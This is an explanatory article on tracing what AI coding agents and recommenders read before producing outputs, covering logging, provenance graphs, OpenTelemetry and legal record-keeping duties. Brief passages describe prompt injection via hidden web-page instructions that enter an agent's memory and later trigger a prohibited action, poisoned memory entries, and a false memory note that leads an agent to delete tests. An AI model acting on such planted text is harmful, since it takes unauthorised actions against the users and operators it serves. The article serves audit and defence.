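# Auditing the provenance of context fed to AI agents and recommendation systems

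## What an AI system reads before it recommends something

A provenance audit traces an AI system's output back to the text the system read before producing it. The output may be a proposal to rewrite part of a program, a shortlist of suppliers, or an action the system took without asking anyone. In each case, a language model worked from text that software had gathered for it: instructions, files, search results, output from other programs, and notes from earlier sessions. The auditor wants to know who or what wrote each piece and how it reached the model. The system may have written some of the pieces itself, so a conclusion from last month can return as a file or a note and look like independent support for the same conclusion today.

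The *context* is everything actually sent to a model as input for one response. The *harness* is the software around the model that assembles the context, runs the programs the model calls and stores the results. An *agent* is a model and a harness working in a loop.

The context an agent reads can change its answer a great deal. In *Memorix*, a paper proposing a memory system for agents, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested agents on coding tasks that depend on the version of a software library. For the library Torch, agents passed 75.6% of tasks with documentation for the right version, 71.1% with no documentation, and 37.8% with documentation for other versions only. The order was the same for Matplotlib, a plotting library (65.9%, 58.7% and 52.7%), but the gap between having the right version's documentation and having only other versions' was smaller.

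### One step of the agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with a set of standing instructions and sends the result to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request to run a tool, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the context and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for its coding agent, Claude Code.

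For *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a research agent called Ark whose loop takes 18 lines of Python, and found the same kind of loop in Codex and in OpenCode, a popular open-source agent.

The model keeps nothing between requests, so the harness has to resend whatever the model needs each time. Codex normally resends the whole conversation, and each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Ark resends only the four most recent steps, along with an automatically generated list of the files the agent has read and the searches it has run. At step ten of an Ark run, the context still includes the name of a file the agent opened at step three, but not its text. What the agent reads therefore differs from step to step.

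Every model also has a maximum context length. When a Codex conversation passes a set threshold, the harness performs *compaction*, replacing the conversation so far with something shorter. Bolin explains that in an early version, the model wrote a plain-text summary and the harness continued from it. In the current version, OpenAI's servers return a list that includes an encrypted item. This complicates an audit because even a user who has saved every request cannot read what that item carried over.

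### The routes by which text gets in

The user's own words are usually a small part of the context. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* walks through a simulated Claude Code session and gives each item an illustrative size in tokens, the words and word fragments in which models process text. When the user asks for a bug fix in 45 tokens, the context already holds 7,850 tokens, including a 4,200-token system prompt, the project's 1,800-token rule file and 680 tokens of notes that the agent wrote in earlier sessions. None of this appears in the user's terminal. The agent then opens four source files totaling 6,900 tokens, and the user sees one line for each.

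Context reaches an AI agent mainly through *rule files*, which hold standing instructions for a project, and *subagents*, which are other agents it starts for side tasks.

| Route | When the text enters | Who may have written it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | With every request | The model's vendor or the harness's developers |
| User prompt | At the start of a turn | The user; for a subagent, the agent that delegated the task |
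| Rule files such as AGENTS.md | At the start of a session, or when the agent opens a file in the folder they govern | Developers, or an agent at their request |
| Files the agent opens | After a tool call | Anyone with write access, the agent included |
| Retrieved documents | When a search returns them | Anyone whose text the search covers |
| Tool results | After a tool call | The program that ran, which the agent may have written |
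| Memory (content an agent stores and may read in a later session) | Partly at the start of a session, partly on demand | Mostly the agent |
| Summaries from compaction | When the context grows too long | The model |
| Messages from other agents | When another agent reports back | That agent |

An item's position in the prompt is a poor guide to who wrote it. Codex gives every item a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority). The "user" role includes what the user typed, instructions collected from several sources, and a harness-generated description of the working directory.

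An auditor also can't assume that the model received the files on disk. Zhang and colleagues placed identical rules in a file named CLAUDE.md and then in one named AGENTS.md, and ran Claude Code four times on each of nine tasks. On three of the tasks, the agent followed the rule in all four runs with CLAUDE.md and in none with AGENTS.md. They attributed this to Claude Code ignoring AGENTS.md. According to Anthropic's documentation of Claude Code's memory, however, versions from 2.1.277 onward read AGENTS.md by default if they find no CLAUDE.md in the working directory or above it. The same repository and request can therefore produce different contexts depending on which version of Claude Code is installed. Claude Code also strips certain hidden comments from CLAUDE.md when it loads the file automatically, but leaves them in when the agent opens the file with its reading tool.

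Subagents add another layer to audit. In Anthropic's simulated session, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result, and only that result enters the main agent's context. An auditor who checks only the main agent's context will find claims without their sources, which are in the subagent's context.

### Provenance and lineage

*Provenance* is the record of where a piece of content came from and what people or programs did to it. *Lineage* is the chain of sources and transformations that led to a particular piece of content. The usual vocabulary for both comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web.

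*PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), the W3C's data model for provenance, distinguishes three types of thing. An *entity* is something with fixed aspects whose history one wants to describe, such as a file or a web page. An *activity* happens over a period of time and acts on entities, such as an edit or one run of a coding agent. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or running software. The term can be confusing here because both a coding agent and the engineer who set it to work are agents in this sense.

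Relations connect the three. An activity *used* an entity if it drew on it. An entity *was generated by* the activity that produced it. Add attribution, which links an entity to the agent responsible for it, and the history of a recommendation becomes a chain of four nodes:

recommendation → *was generated by* → agent run → *used* → document → *was attributed to* → author

The chain runs from the output back to its source document. It can go further, because some activity also generated that document, using other entities. The lineage is this chain traced back as far as the records allow.

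Another relation, *was derived from*, would link the recommendation directly to the document, but it does not follow from the others. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes a paint and never puts it on the canvas. The activity used the paint and generated the painting, but nobody would normally say that the painting derives from that paint. Derivation requires use and generation, but the source must also have influenced the result, and the standard deliberately leaves open how to establish that. AI agents often read files that have no such influence; an agent might open thirty, only three of which made any difference. A harness can log that a file entered the context, but the log entry does not show that the file changed the answer.

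*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing agents and builds on PROV. It starts from the *trace*, the recorded events and content of one agent run, and separates influence from support. A false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it, and a document can support a recommendation even if it played no part in producing it. An auditor who writes "based on the design document" needs to decide which relation is meant, and whether software logged the link, someone inferred it afterwards or the agent merely declared it.

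### When the author is the system itself

*Self-produced context* is context that the system under audit wrote, or that anyone derived from something it wrote. Here, the author at the far end of the four-node chain is the system that carried out the run, perhaps with a few documents in between.

Some AI products write part of their own context. In Claude Code's auto memory feature, which is on by default in local sessions, the agent writes notes to itself about the user, the corrections it has received and the state of ongoing work. At the start of every conversation, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index, whichever comes first. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness deletes old session transcripts after a retention period but keeps the memory files, so an auditor may find a note without the transcript that would explain why the agent wrote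 it.

Rule files are a less obvious case of text the agent may have written itself. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as instructions that the user writes, but the `/init` command has the agent examine the code and draft the file. When the first bug fix in Anthropic's simulated session is finished, the context contains 19,685 tokens. The agent wrote about 2,880 of them (its old notes, analysis, edits and closing summary), or 15%. If the team had generated the project's rule file with `/init` and left it unedited, the agent's share of the same context would be 24%.

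Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, gives the loop a compact formal statement:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t, the model π chooses an action a based on the current input x, the goals g and whatever the reading function R retrieves from memory M. The updating function U then produces the next state of the memory from the old memory, the input, the action, the feedback o from the environment and any reward signal r. Because each action depends on the memory and the next state of the memory depends on that action, one bad entry can affect many later steps.

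Memory can still be well worth having. Du cites a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions, on which completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when researchers replaced an agent that actively managed its memory with one that relied on a long context alone. So the fact that an agent wrote a passage is no reason to throw it out. It is a reason to ask what the passage rests on, and for that "the system" has to mean something definite. There are four degrees:

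- The same run. The agent reads its own plan, an edit it made ten minutes ago or a summary from compaction.
- An earlier run of the same deployment, meaning one installation of the agent with its own settings, files and memory. Last month's notes belong here.
- The same model elsewhere. Another company's agent, running on the same model, wrote a web page that a search now returns.
- Another AI. A different model wrote the text. Strictly speaking this is not self-produced, but an auditor who can tell only that a machine wrote a page has no way yet to separate it from the other three.

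The more closely two documents' sources are related, the less evidence their agreement adds. A compaction summary that agrees with the run it summarises adds none. A note from an earlier run may well add some, because the agent may have had a test result then that it lacks now, though any mistake in the note carries over too. Text from the same model elsewhere probably rests on different inputs but is open to the same systematic errors. Even two different models may have trained on much of the same material, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two people who had never met.

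It also determines where the evidence is. For the same run, a complete trace should settle the matter. For earlier runs, the auditor depends on what the operator kept. Beyond the deployment, other organisations hold most of the relevant records, and the auditor may only be able to estimate a probability.

### Recommenders that learn from behaviour

A social media feed or an online shop's recommender instead relies mainly on logs of what people clicked, bought, watched to the end or scrolled past. Nobody wrote these logs to argue for anything, but they don't simply record what people want, because people can only click on what they see, and the recommender chose much of what they saw. Each *exposure*, one showing of an item to a user, can leave a trace in the data the system later learns from, which creates a feedback loop. A click that would not have happened without an earlier recommendation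 is the recommender's counterpart to a self-written note.

### A running example

The following case is constructed and its figures are invented. A software team's coding agent recommends replacing the database library in the team's product, and the team has to decide whether to follow the recommendation. Before making it, the agent read 12,000 tokens:

- 5,000 tokens of code that people on the team wrote
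- 3,000 tokens of a design note that the agent itself wrote a month earlier
- 2,000 tokens of a wiki page in which an engineer summarised that note
- 2,000 tokens of documentation from the vendor

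## Choosing the question the audit must answer

The team with the database recommendation might ask whether the agent "used" its old design note. The question has at least five readings, and the answer can be yes to one and no to the next. In rising order of difficulty, the auditor could test these claims:

1. The note was available. The evidence is a record of which files, memory entries and search indexes the agent could reach at the time. An available file may still never reach the model, as happened with the AGENTS.md files that Claude Code ignored.
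2. The note was in the context. The evidence is the request exactly as the harness sent it. A note can be in the context and leave no mark on the answer.
3. Content in the output derives from the note. The auditor looks for a figure, phrase or argument that the agent copied or reworded, then rules out other sources for it. Suppose the recommendation repeats the note's estimate that the switch will take three weeks. If the wiki page repeats the estimate too, the agent might have written the same sentence without the note.
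4. The note changed the output. Someone has to *replay* the step, meaning run it again, with the note removed or altered. It helps to say in advance what counts as a change, because removing the note could alter the wording and leave the recommendation as it was.
5. The note was permitted to change the output. This takes the evidence for claim 4 plus a rule that was in force at the time. An agent may properly summarise a web page for a user, but a sentence hidden in that page should not decide who receives the user's email. If the team never had a rule about agents relying on their own notes, there is nothing to test this claim against.

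A later claim can also hold when an earlier one fails. Suppose an agent's memory contains a false entry that the team has dropped support for Windows, and the agent deletes the Windows tests. In a replay without the entry, the agent keeps the tests. Claim 4 holds because the entry changed what the agent did, but claim 3 fails because the delete command contains no text from the entry. Because the entry is false, it gave the agent no good reason to delete the tests.

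None of the five claims establishes whether a recommendation is justified, so an auditor who has to judge its merits needs to ask separately whether the evidence supports it.

### Nine relations between inputs and outputs

Wang and colleagues make these distinctions more finely in their survey of agent tracing. They define nine relations and group them into four families by the kind of evidence that establishes each relation.

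| Family | Relation | Meaning | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic support | Support | One item gives good grounds for a claim or an action | Read both |
| | Contradict | Two items conflict | Read both |
| | Invalidate | New evidence makes an earlier record unusable | Read both; check dates and authority |
| Content derivation | Derive | One item is a transformation of another | Check whether its content comes from the other |
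| Causal dependence | Trigger | Something caused a step to happen | Replay, or a log if the harness starts the step automatically on an event |
| | Depend-on | Something shaped how a step went | Replay, removal of inputs, or tracking of data flow |
| Procedural dependence | Use | A step took in an item | Harness log |
| | Generate | A step produced an item | Harness log |
| | Update | A new version replaced an old one | Harness log if the memory store keeps versions; otherwise judgement |

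Use, Generate and Derive come from PROV, the web standard for provenance. Support and Contradict have no counterpart there, because they compare the content of things, while PROV records how things came about. The survey deliberately omits a "came before" relation. If an agent opened one file and then edited another, the order alone is no evidence that the edit depended on the first file.

Claim 2 corresponds roughly to Use, claim 3 to Derive, and claim 4 to Trigger or Depend-on. Claims 1 and 5 have no corresponding relation, because a file can be available without any step accessing it, and permission depends on a rule as well as on what happened.

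The choice of relation affects what an audit should measure. Wang and colleagues consider a defence against poisoned memory, false entries that an attacker has planted. The audit should measure whether the defence catches a Trigger that has no Support behind it. The agent's overall task success rate can be a poor measure, because if the poisoned entries are few and the agent retrieves them only for the queries they target, a defence could block every one of them and barely change that rate.

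### Logged, judged or merely stated

Two auditors can draw the same arrow from the design note to the recommendation on very different evidence. Wang and colleagues therefore grade each link by its origin. An *instrumented* link is one that the agent's software logged as it ran. An *inferred* link is a later judgement by a person or a model. A *declared* link is the agent's own report, and it is the weakest of the three. (They reserve a fourth label, "derived", for links that someone computes from an existing provenance graph.)

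Use and Generate are always instrumented. Depend-on is always inferred, since no log entry can record what would have happened otherwise. Support is inferred when an outside judge assigns it and declared when the agent asserts it.

This puts citations among the declared links. A model can cite a passage that does not support the attached sentence, or one it never relied on. Stated reasoning is also a declared link. When an agent writes "I recommend this because of the design note", that sentence is also model output, and nobody has observed the computation that led to the recommendation. The model may also have acted on a memory entry it never mentions. Auditors can still use stated reasons as leads and test them by replay.

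Blame for a failure is an inferred link. A log can record that a subagent sent a message, but whether the message caused a failure depends on what would have happened without it. An audit report should present recorded and inferred links separately, because a single accuracy figure for both would mix log entries with judgments.

No benchmark in the survey's catalogue tests the complete chain from inputs to output. If a vendor claims its product offers full provenance, the buyer should ask which links in that chain have been tested.

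That finding comes from a collection of 71 works, which Wang and colleagues built by following citations in both directions from 15 starting works. It contains 51 peer-reviewed papers, 17 preprints and 3 standards or specifications. They call the collection curated and warn that a work's absence from their tables does not mean that no such work exists. They screened and coded the works themselves, without an independent second coder, so nobody knows how often another reader would have disagreed. The preprints cluster in observability and runtime security, the areas closest to an auditor's work, and Wang and colleagues advise giving less weight to conclusions there. I would read "no benchmark" as "none found in a careful search from 15 starting works".

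### What each level of access permits

An auditor who has only the output can still check whether the cited documents support the recommendation, by obtaining them and comparing each claim with its source. But the output alone isn't enough to verify the agent's account of what it read.

An auditor can establish from logs that the note was in the context, provided the logs hold the text as sent. The auditor can also use them to judge whether content in the output derives from the note. Gaps remain where the operator cannot read its own records, such as the encrypted item in Codex's compacted conversations.

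For claim 4, the auditor needs replay, and more detailed logging is no substitute. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend logging at the level of steps and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to replay them and on a procedure for judging support. That procedure needs a fixed threshold for what counts as support and a published rate of agreement between judges. They say that without replay, the record allows reconstruction and attribution but no claim about what would have happened otherwise. The advice works only if the step-level log holds full content, because an auditor cannot replay a list of file names.

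Access to model internals means having the weights (the numbers fixed in training) and the activations (the values the model computes as it reads). With the weights, an auditor can rerun a model after its vendor has withdrawn it. Activations may offer clues to how the model handled a passage, but any link they suggest between the passage and the output is still inferred, and replay is a sensible check.

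### What the law requires operators to keep

An auditor who arrives after the event depends on what someone was required to record or chose to record. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs are meant to serve three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market, and helping deployers monitor its operation. A provider develops the system or markets it under its own name, and a deployer uses it.

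The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces against a database. Their logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act offers no specific guidance on which data to record for other high-risk systems.

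So Article 12 contains no explicit duty to keep the full context. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial site, shows the Act's definition of "input data" as data that a system receives or acquires and on the basis of which it produces an output. An agent's context fits that description well, but the article mentions input data only in its rules for biometric systems, and those rules cover only input data for which the search found a match. A provider could argue that a log of times, tool names and errors serves the three purposes. An auditor could reply that some risks are impossible to identify without the full context, and the article does not settle the argument.

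Whoever controls the logs must keep them. Article 19 covers this duty for providers, and *Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, requires deployers to keep automatically generated logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for tracing context that the agent produced itself, because an operator may lawfully delete a session's log while the agent still reads notes from that session.

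These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and credit assessment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the EU product-safety laws in Annex I. Older guides still give the August 2026 date, including *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

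The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26, but it lets the European Commission limit Articles 12 and 19 for some product-related systems where other EU law protects people at least as well. It also confirms a grace period. If the first unit of a system model was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, later units can go on sale without the new obligations until the design changes significantly.

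A coding agent that recommends a database library would not normally count as high-risk. For the team in the running example, which records survive depends on the product's settings and the team's habits.

Illinois instead requires audits of the companies that develop the largest models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. California and New York require no independent audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *Illinois Enacts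 Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer may forbid copying them or require that they be reviewed on its premises. The report must describe the audit's method and the kind of information reviewed. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and keep the unredacted version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

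The audit, however, covers whether the company complies with the Act's section on managing catastrophic risk, including its published safety framework. That section does not require anyone to trace an individual output or keep the context behind it, so a developer could pass every year and still be unable to say what its agent read before making a particular recommendation.

### Scoping the audit

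Since the law rarely fixes the question, the auditor and whoever commissions the audit have to agree on it, preferably in writing and before anyone opens the logs. For the database recommendation, the agreement could read as follows:

1. Output: the recommendation to replace the library, copied word for word, with the time and the identifier of the run. Later edits by the team are out of scope.
2. Claim: the agent's own earlier writing changed the recommendation (claim 4). Whether replacing the library is a good idea is a separate job for an engineer.
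3. System boundary: this deployment of the agent. The design note and the wiki page then both count as self-produced. The vendor's documentation is outside the boundary unless its lineage leads back to this agent.
4. Period: from the start of the session that produced the note to the moment of the recommendation. If the note rests on older notes, the period has to reach back further.
5. Access: the full context of both runs, the wiki's edit history, and permission to replay the final step on the same model version. If the model is no longer available, the parties should drop to claim 3 now rather than discover the problem halfway through.
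6. Failure: the recommendation fails if it disappears in more than half of the replays without the note and the wiki page. If records are missing or replay proves impossible, the result is "not established", which nobody may report as a pass.

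## Recording what an agent read at each step

The team in the running example can study the full context of both runs only if the harness saved it at the time. The model's provider also receives each request, but by then the harness has combined the files, notes and search results into one block of text. The harness handles each passage as it arrives, so it can record its source.

Some companies instead log at a gateway, a proxy that carries their traffic to model providers. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, acknowledges that a gateway does not capture model calls that bypass it, or planning, retrieval and tool work inside the application.

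### A procedure for the harness

A *segment* here means a piece of context with a single source, such as one file or one search result. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from content, which in practice changes if even one character changes. With these, the harness can record a run as follows:

1. When text arrives from a file, a search, a tool or another agent, save it as a segment with an identifier, a hash and its source.
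2. When building a request, list its segments in order and note anything the harness cut, stripped or reworded.
3. Just before sending the request, save the finished text, or its hash if the segments already hold every word. A harness that waits for the response can lose the record in a crash, even though the model received the request.
4. When the response arrives, save it with the provider's response identifier, the model name and the token counts.
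5. If the response requests a tool, save the arguments, the result and any change the tool made outside the agent. The result becomes a new segment.
6. Rebuild the request from its segments and compare its hash with that of the finished text. A mismatch means that some text came in by an unrecorded route or changed on the way.

The comparison in step 6 works only if the harness always turns a record into bytes the same way, since an extra space changes the hash. *Actions with Receipts* (2026), which proposes replayable audit records for agents, therefore includes fixed serialization rules and a set of expected hashes that other developers can use to test their implementations.

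The harness can also miss things, such as changes a shell command makes to files that don't appear in its printed output. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) addresses this with three recorders outside the agent: one on the traffic to its tools, one in the shell and one on the file system. After the session, a program separate from the agent compares their records with the agent's own account and scores how well they match.

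### What each record should contain

There is no agreed set of fields, and Wang and colleagues list a unified trace format as an open problem in their survey. *Auditable Agents* (2026) treats each log entry as a partial observation of one or more steps. It offers a useful test of a log, based on which fields of a step an auditor can recover from the whole record, and even a very long log can do poorly on it.

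A provenance audit needs nine fields:

| Field | What to save | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt as sent | The final text, after the harness has filled in templates and made any cuts | A template with a slot for "relevant notes" leaves the auditor guessing which notes filled it |
| Segment identifiers and hashes | One of each per segment, in order | The auditor cannot reliably separate the design note from the wiki page or match either to an earlier run |
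| Source address and version | File path and commit, or web address and time of reading | The auditor may examine a later edit of the wiki page |
| Retrieval query and ranks | The search text, the results in order, and which of them entered the context | Nobody can tell whether the agent looked for reasons to keep the old library |
| Tool arguments and results | Both in full, including errors | "All tests passed" may describe a run that skipped the failing tests |
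| Model and settings | The model that answered, its settings and the tool definitions | A replay may use a different model without anyone noticing |
| Parent step | The identifier of the step that started this one | Steps that ran in parallel become hard to put in order |
| Delegating agent | Who assigned the task, back to a person | A subagent's report can pass for a second opinion |
| Effect in the world | Files changed, messages sent, approvals, number of executions | A request to send an email is no evidence that it went out, or that it went out only once |

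For retrieval, *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* records the identifiers of the passages that entered the context, along with token counts, but not the sources the agent could have searched. These identifiers are evidence for claim 2 (the note was in the context), while a list of searchable sources would support only claim 1.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds several items for security work. Its format labels each segment for trustworthiness and confidentiality, and keeps hashes of the rule files, tool definitions and recalled memories that went into the context. If the agent works by clicking on a screen, the record includes the element it clicked and a hash of the screenshot. A hash can establish that the agent received a rule, but not that anything enforced it. The paper cites a finding that 84–96% of the security rules in instruction files had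 no control enforcing them.

Code and memory entries need more detail than a general record provides. Code needs to be attributed to the session that wrote it, sometimes line by line, and a memory entry needs a link to the run that stored it.

### PROV-AGENT and the provenance graph

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C's PROV standard to record an agent's steps in the same graph as the ordinary programs around it. It represents an AI agent as a type of PROV agent, tool executions and model calls as activities, and prompts, responses and decisions as entities. The graph links a model call to the prompt it *used* and the response it generated, and attributes that response to the AI agent. The relation *was informed by* links a tool execution to the model calls it relied on.

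The system captures these events through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A developer adds a one-line marker, called a decorator, above the code of each MCP tool, and the software then records the tool's inputs and outputs whenever it runs. A wrapper around the connection to the language model records each prompt, the response, and details such as the model's name and temperature (a setting for how random its output is). Flowcept, an existing open-source system, collects the events and stores them in a database.

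Coverage therefore depends on the developer. A tool without the decorator, or a model call outside the wrapper, would be missing from the graph unless something else recorded it. The first implementation stores only an agent's identifier and name, although the data model can also hold the versions of the model and tools.

Souza and colleagues tried the system on a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors on the printer send data to a supercomputer, which simulates and scores the options for the next layer. An agent then uses GPT-4o, running in the cloud, to choose one. Each choice is an input to the next, and a print can have thousands of layers, so one mistake could affect every layer above it.

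They show how the graph would answer five queries:

- What is the complete lineage of a decision, back to the first input?
- What did the agent decide at layer 2, which options did it have and what was its reasoning?
- Which prompt and response lie behind a surprising decision?
- How did a decision influence later activities?
- Where did faulty data start, and where did it spread?

The evaluation shows that a single graph can cover the printer, the supercomputer and the cloud, and that someone can use it to trace a decision back to a sensor reading. Souza and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. They ran the queries on a workflow that mimicked the real one, because the live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. They give no figures for how much the recording slowed the work or how many events it missed.

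The graph also can't fully answer some of the queries. The "reasoning" in the second query is the model's own response, so it is a declared link. The fourth follows *used* and *was generated by* links forward to find later steps that took in the decision, directly or through other steps. Determining whether the decision changed any of those steps requires replay.

The attribution links are valuable, though, for finding self-produced context. An auditor could query the graph for every input attributed to the agent. In the printing project, this would return the previous layer's decision. In the database case, it would return the design note, but it would miss the wiki page unless someone had recorded that the engineer based the page on the note.

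### OpenTelemetry traces

Many coding agents already export records through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its operation. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, the Copilot assistant in the VS Code editor exports full traces. Codex and Claude Code export log events and metrics, and Claude Code also has beta support for traces.

An OpenTelemetry trace is made up of *spans*, each of which records one operation's start, end, attributes and parent span. Older tracing had spans for web requests and database queries but none for calling an agent, as the database vendor Greptime (2026) notes. The conventions for generative AI add spans for agent calls. A typical trace has one span for the whole agent run and, beneath it, one for each model call and tool execution.

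The conventions are still changing. In June 2026, the project moved them to their own repository. Boyu Wang found that by 21 August the repository had no official release and still carried the status "Development". The project says existing software built for version 1.36 or earlier should keep its old field names by default. Two tools can therefore record the same fact under different names, and an auditor who searches for only one name will miss records.

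The pre-move edition of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires a model-call span to record the operation and the provider. It recommends also recording the token counts, the reason the model stopped and the name of the model that answered. That name can be more specific than the one requested. In the documentation's example, "gpt-4-0613" answers a request for "gpt-4".

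Users have to switch on the recording of all content, which covers system instructions, input and output messages, tool definitions, arguments and results, search queries, and retrieved documents. In the database case, a trace with default settings could record that the model read 12,000 tokens but include none of the text.

For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the span. Software can offer a *hook*, a point where the operator's own code receives the messages and uploads them. The hook should run even when the content settings are off, and even for spans dropped by *sampling*, which keeps only some traces to save space. This makes the hook a good place to capture evidence, but it may also alter the messages, for instance to remove personal data. The harness should therefore hash the request as sent, before the hook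 runs.

Even a complete trace of this kind does not establish the text's lineage, because a parent link records only which operation started another, not where the text came from. If the agent opens the design note with a tool and then calls the model, the two spans share a parent but have no link between them. The auditor can connect them if content recording is on, because the tool call's identifier appears both in the tool span and beside the result in the next model call's messages.

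The record then traces content back only as far as the tool that returned it. For each retrieved document, the conventions specify only an identifier and a relevance score. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* page, which lists the fields that moved to the new repository, has none for a content hash, a source version or the document's author. Teams that want to audit their agents should add custom fields for all three.

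### Full snapshots or one copy of each segment

The simplest way to save contexts is to store every request in full. This duplicates a lot of text, because an agent such as Codex normally resends the whole conversation each time.

*Content-addressed storage* keeps each segment once, under its hash. Each request is then stored as an ordered list of hashes. Take a run of 40 model calls whose context starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 with each call:

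Snapshots: 40 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 39) = 1,960,000 tokens

Stored once each: 10,000 + 39 × 2,000 = 88,000 tokens

Content-addressed storage needs about 22 times less text than saving the full context at every call. The hash lists add only about 26 kilobytes if the opening context is one segment and each call adds another, which makes 820 hashes of 32 bytes each. The saving grows with the length of the run. At 80 calls, full copies would take 7,120,000 tokens and content-addressed storage would take 168,000, about 42 times less.

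An agent that drops old steps from its context, as Ark does, repeats less text, so deduplication saves less storage. Savings also shrink if the harness writes the current time into a 4,000-token system prompt and stores the prompt as one segment, because every call then produces a new hash and a new copy of the whole prompt. Storing the time as a separate segment avoids this.

In content-addressed storage, a single damaged segment can corrupt the record of every request that included it. A reasonable compromise is to also store one full snapshot of the call that produced the recommendation. If that was the last of the 40 calls, the snapshot adds 88,000 tokens, and the total is still about one-eleventh the size of a full set of snapshots. Keeping fewer copies also makes deletion easier. To delete a customer's address, the operator removes it from one segment and one snapshot instead of up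 to 40 snapshots.

### Records that look complete and aren't

Cuts to the text are easy to miss. OpenTelemetry lets software shorten individual messages while keeping the record's structure intact, so a shortened record can still open without an error. Many saved messages ending at the same length suggests that they were cut. The auditor also has to find out which software cut them, because the model never received text that the harness removed before sending a file, but it did receive text that only the logging software removed.

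*K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an open-source research assistant whose recorder has fixed limits and usefully marks each step where it reaches one. It stores tool arguments over 4 kilobytes as a shortened preview. For a file over 512 megabytes, it keeps the size and timestamp and marks the file as not fingerprinted. It records up to 200 file links per step and reports how many it dropped.

Web pages can change after the agent has read them. An auditor who opens the vendor's documentation today may find a warning that was not there when the agent made its recommendation. If the harness kept only a hash, the auditor can tell that the page has changed, but not whether someone added the warning or just updated the date in the footer. To find out, the auditor needs the text saved at the time of reading. Local files can change too. *K-Dense BYOK* labels each one current, stale or unverified and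 flags any citation written before the file's latest version.

Some context never passes through the harness in readable form. Codex's compaction item is encrypted, for example, and some providers store the conversation on their own servers, so a new request may contain only the latest message and a conversation identifier. The auditor can look for hidden text by comparing token counts. If the saved request has 12,000 tokens and the provider reports 15,500 input tokens, roughly 3,500 came from somewhere else. Message formatting also uses tokens, so the auditor should first measure the usual gap with a short test request.

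The model provider's servers can also retain state after a clean-up. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a chain of failures that starts when an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction. Content from the page enters the agent's memory, and in a later session the agent retrieves it and takes a prohibited action. The harness then restores the working files to an earlier state, but the server running the model keeps the values it computed from that session's text, so a record of the files alone would make the clean-up look complete.

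Subagents can be missing from a trace if the software logs them under a different identifier. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires an agent identifier only where applicable and a conversation identifier only where one is available, so an operator can follow the conventions and still not record the link between a subagent and its parent. The auditor should look for delegated tasks with no matching run, and for runs with no parent. The auditor can also compare the trace with the provider's bill, which may list more model calls.

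If the harness saves only a reference to a conversation on the provider's servers, the record loses that content when the provider deletes the conversation. A typical sign is that all references from before a certain date fail while more recent ones still work. The operator should find out before the first run how long the provider keeps conversations, and copy the content before that period ends.

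### Keeping the text or only its hash

Recording the raw text lets an auditor see what the agent read, judge whether it supports the recommendation, and replay the step. The text may also contain customer data, passwords and private messages, so OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default.

A hash takes up almost no space and lets the auditor confirm that a given copy of the design note is the one the agent read. But the auditor can't recover the note from its hash, so if every copy is gone, the auditor can't read it or replay the step. A hash also doesn't fully protect short or predictable text. Someone who knows that a segment contains one of 10,000 customer numbers can hash all 10,000 and look for the match. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this, but the auditor then needs the key to check a copy.

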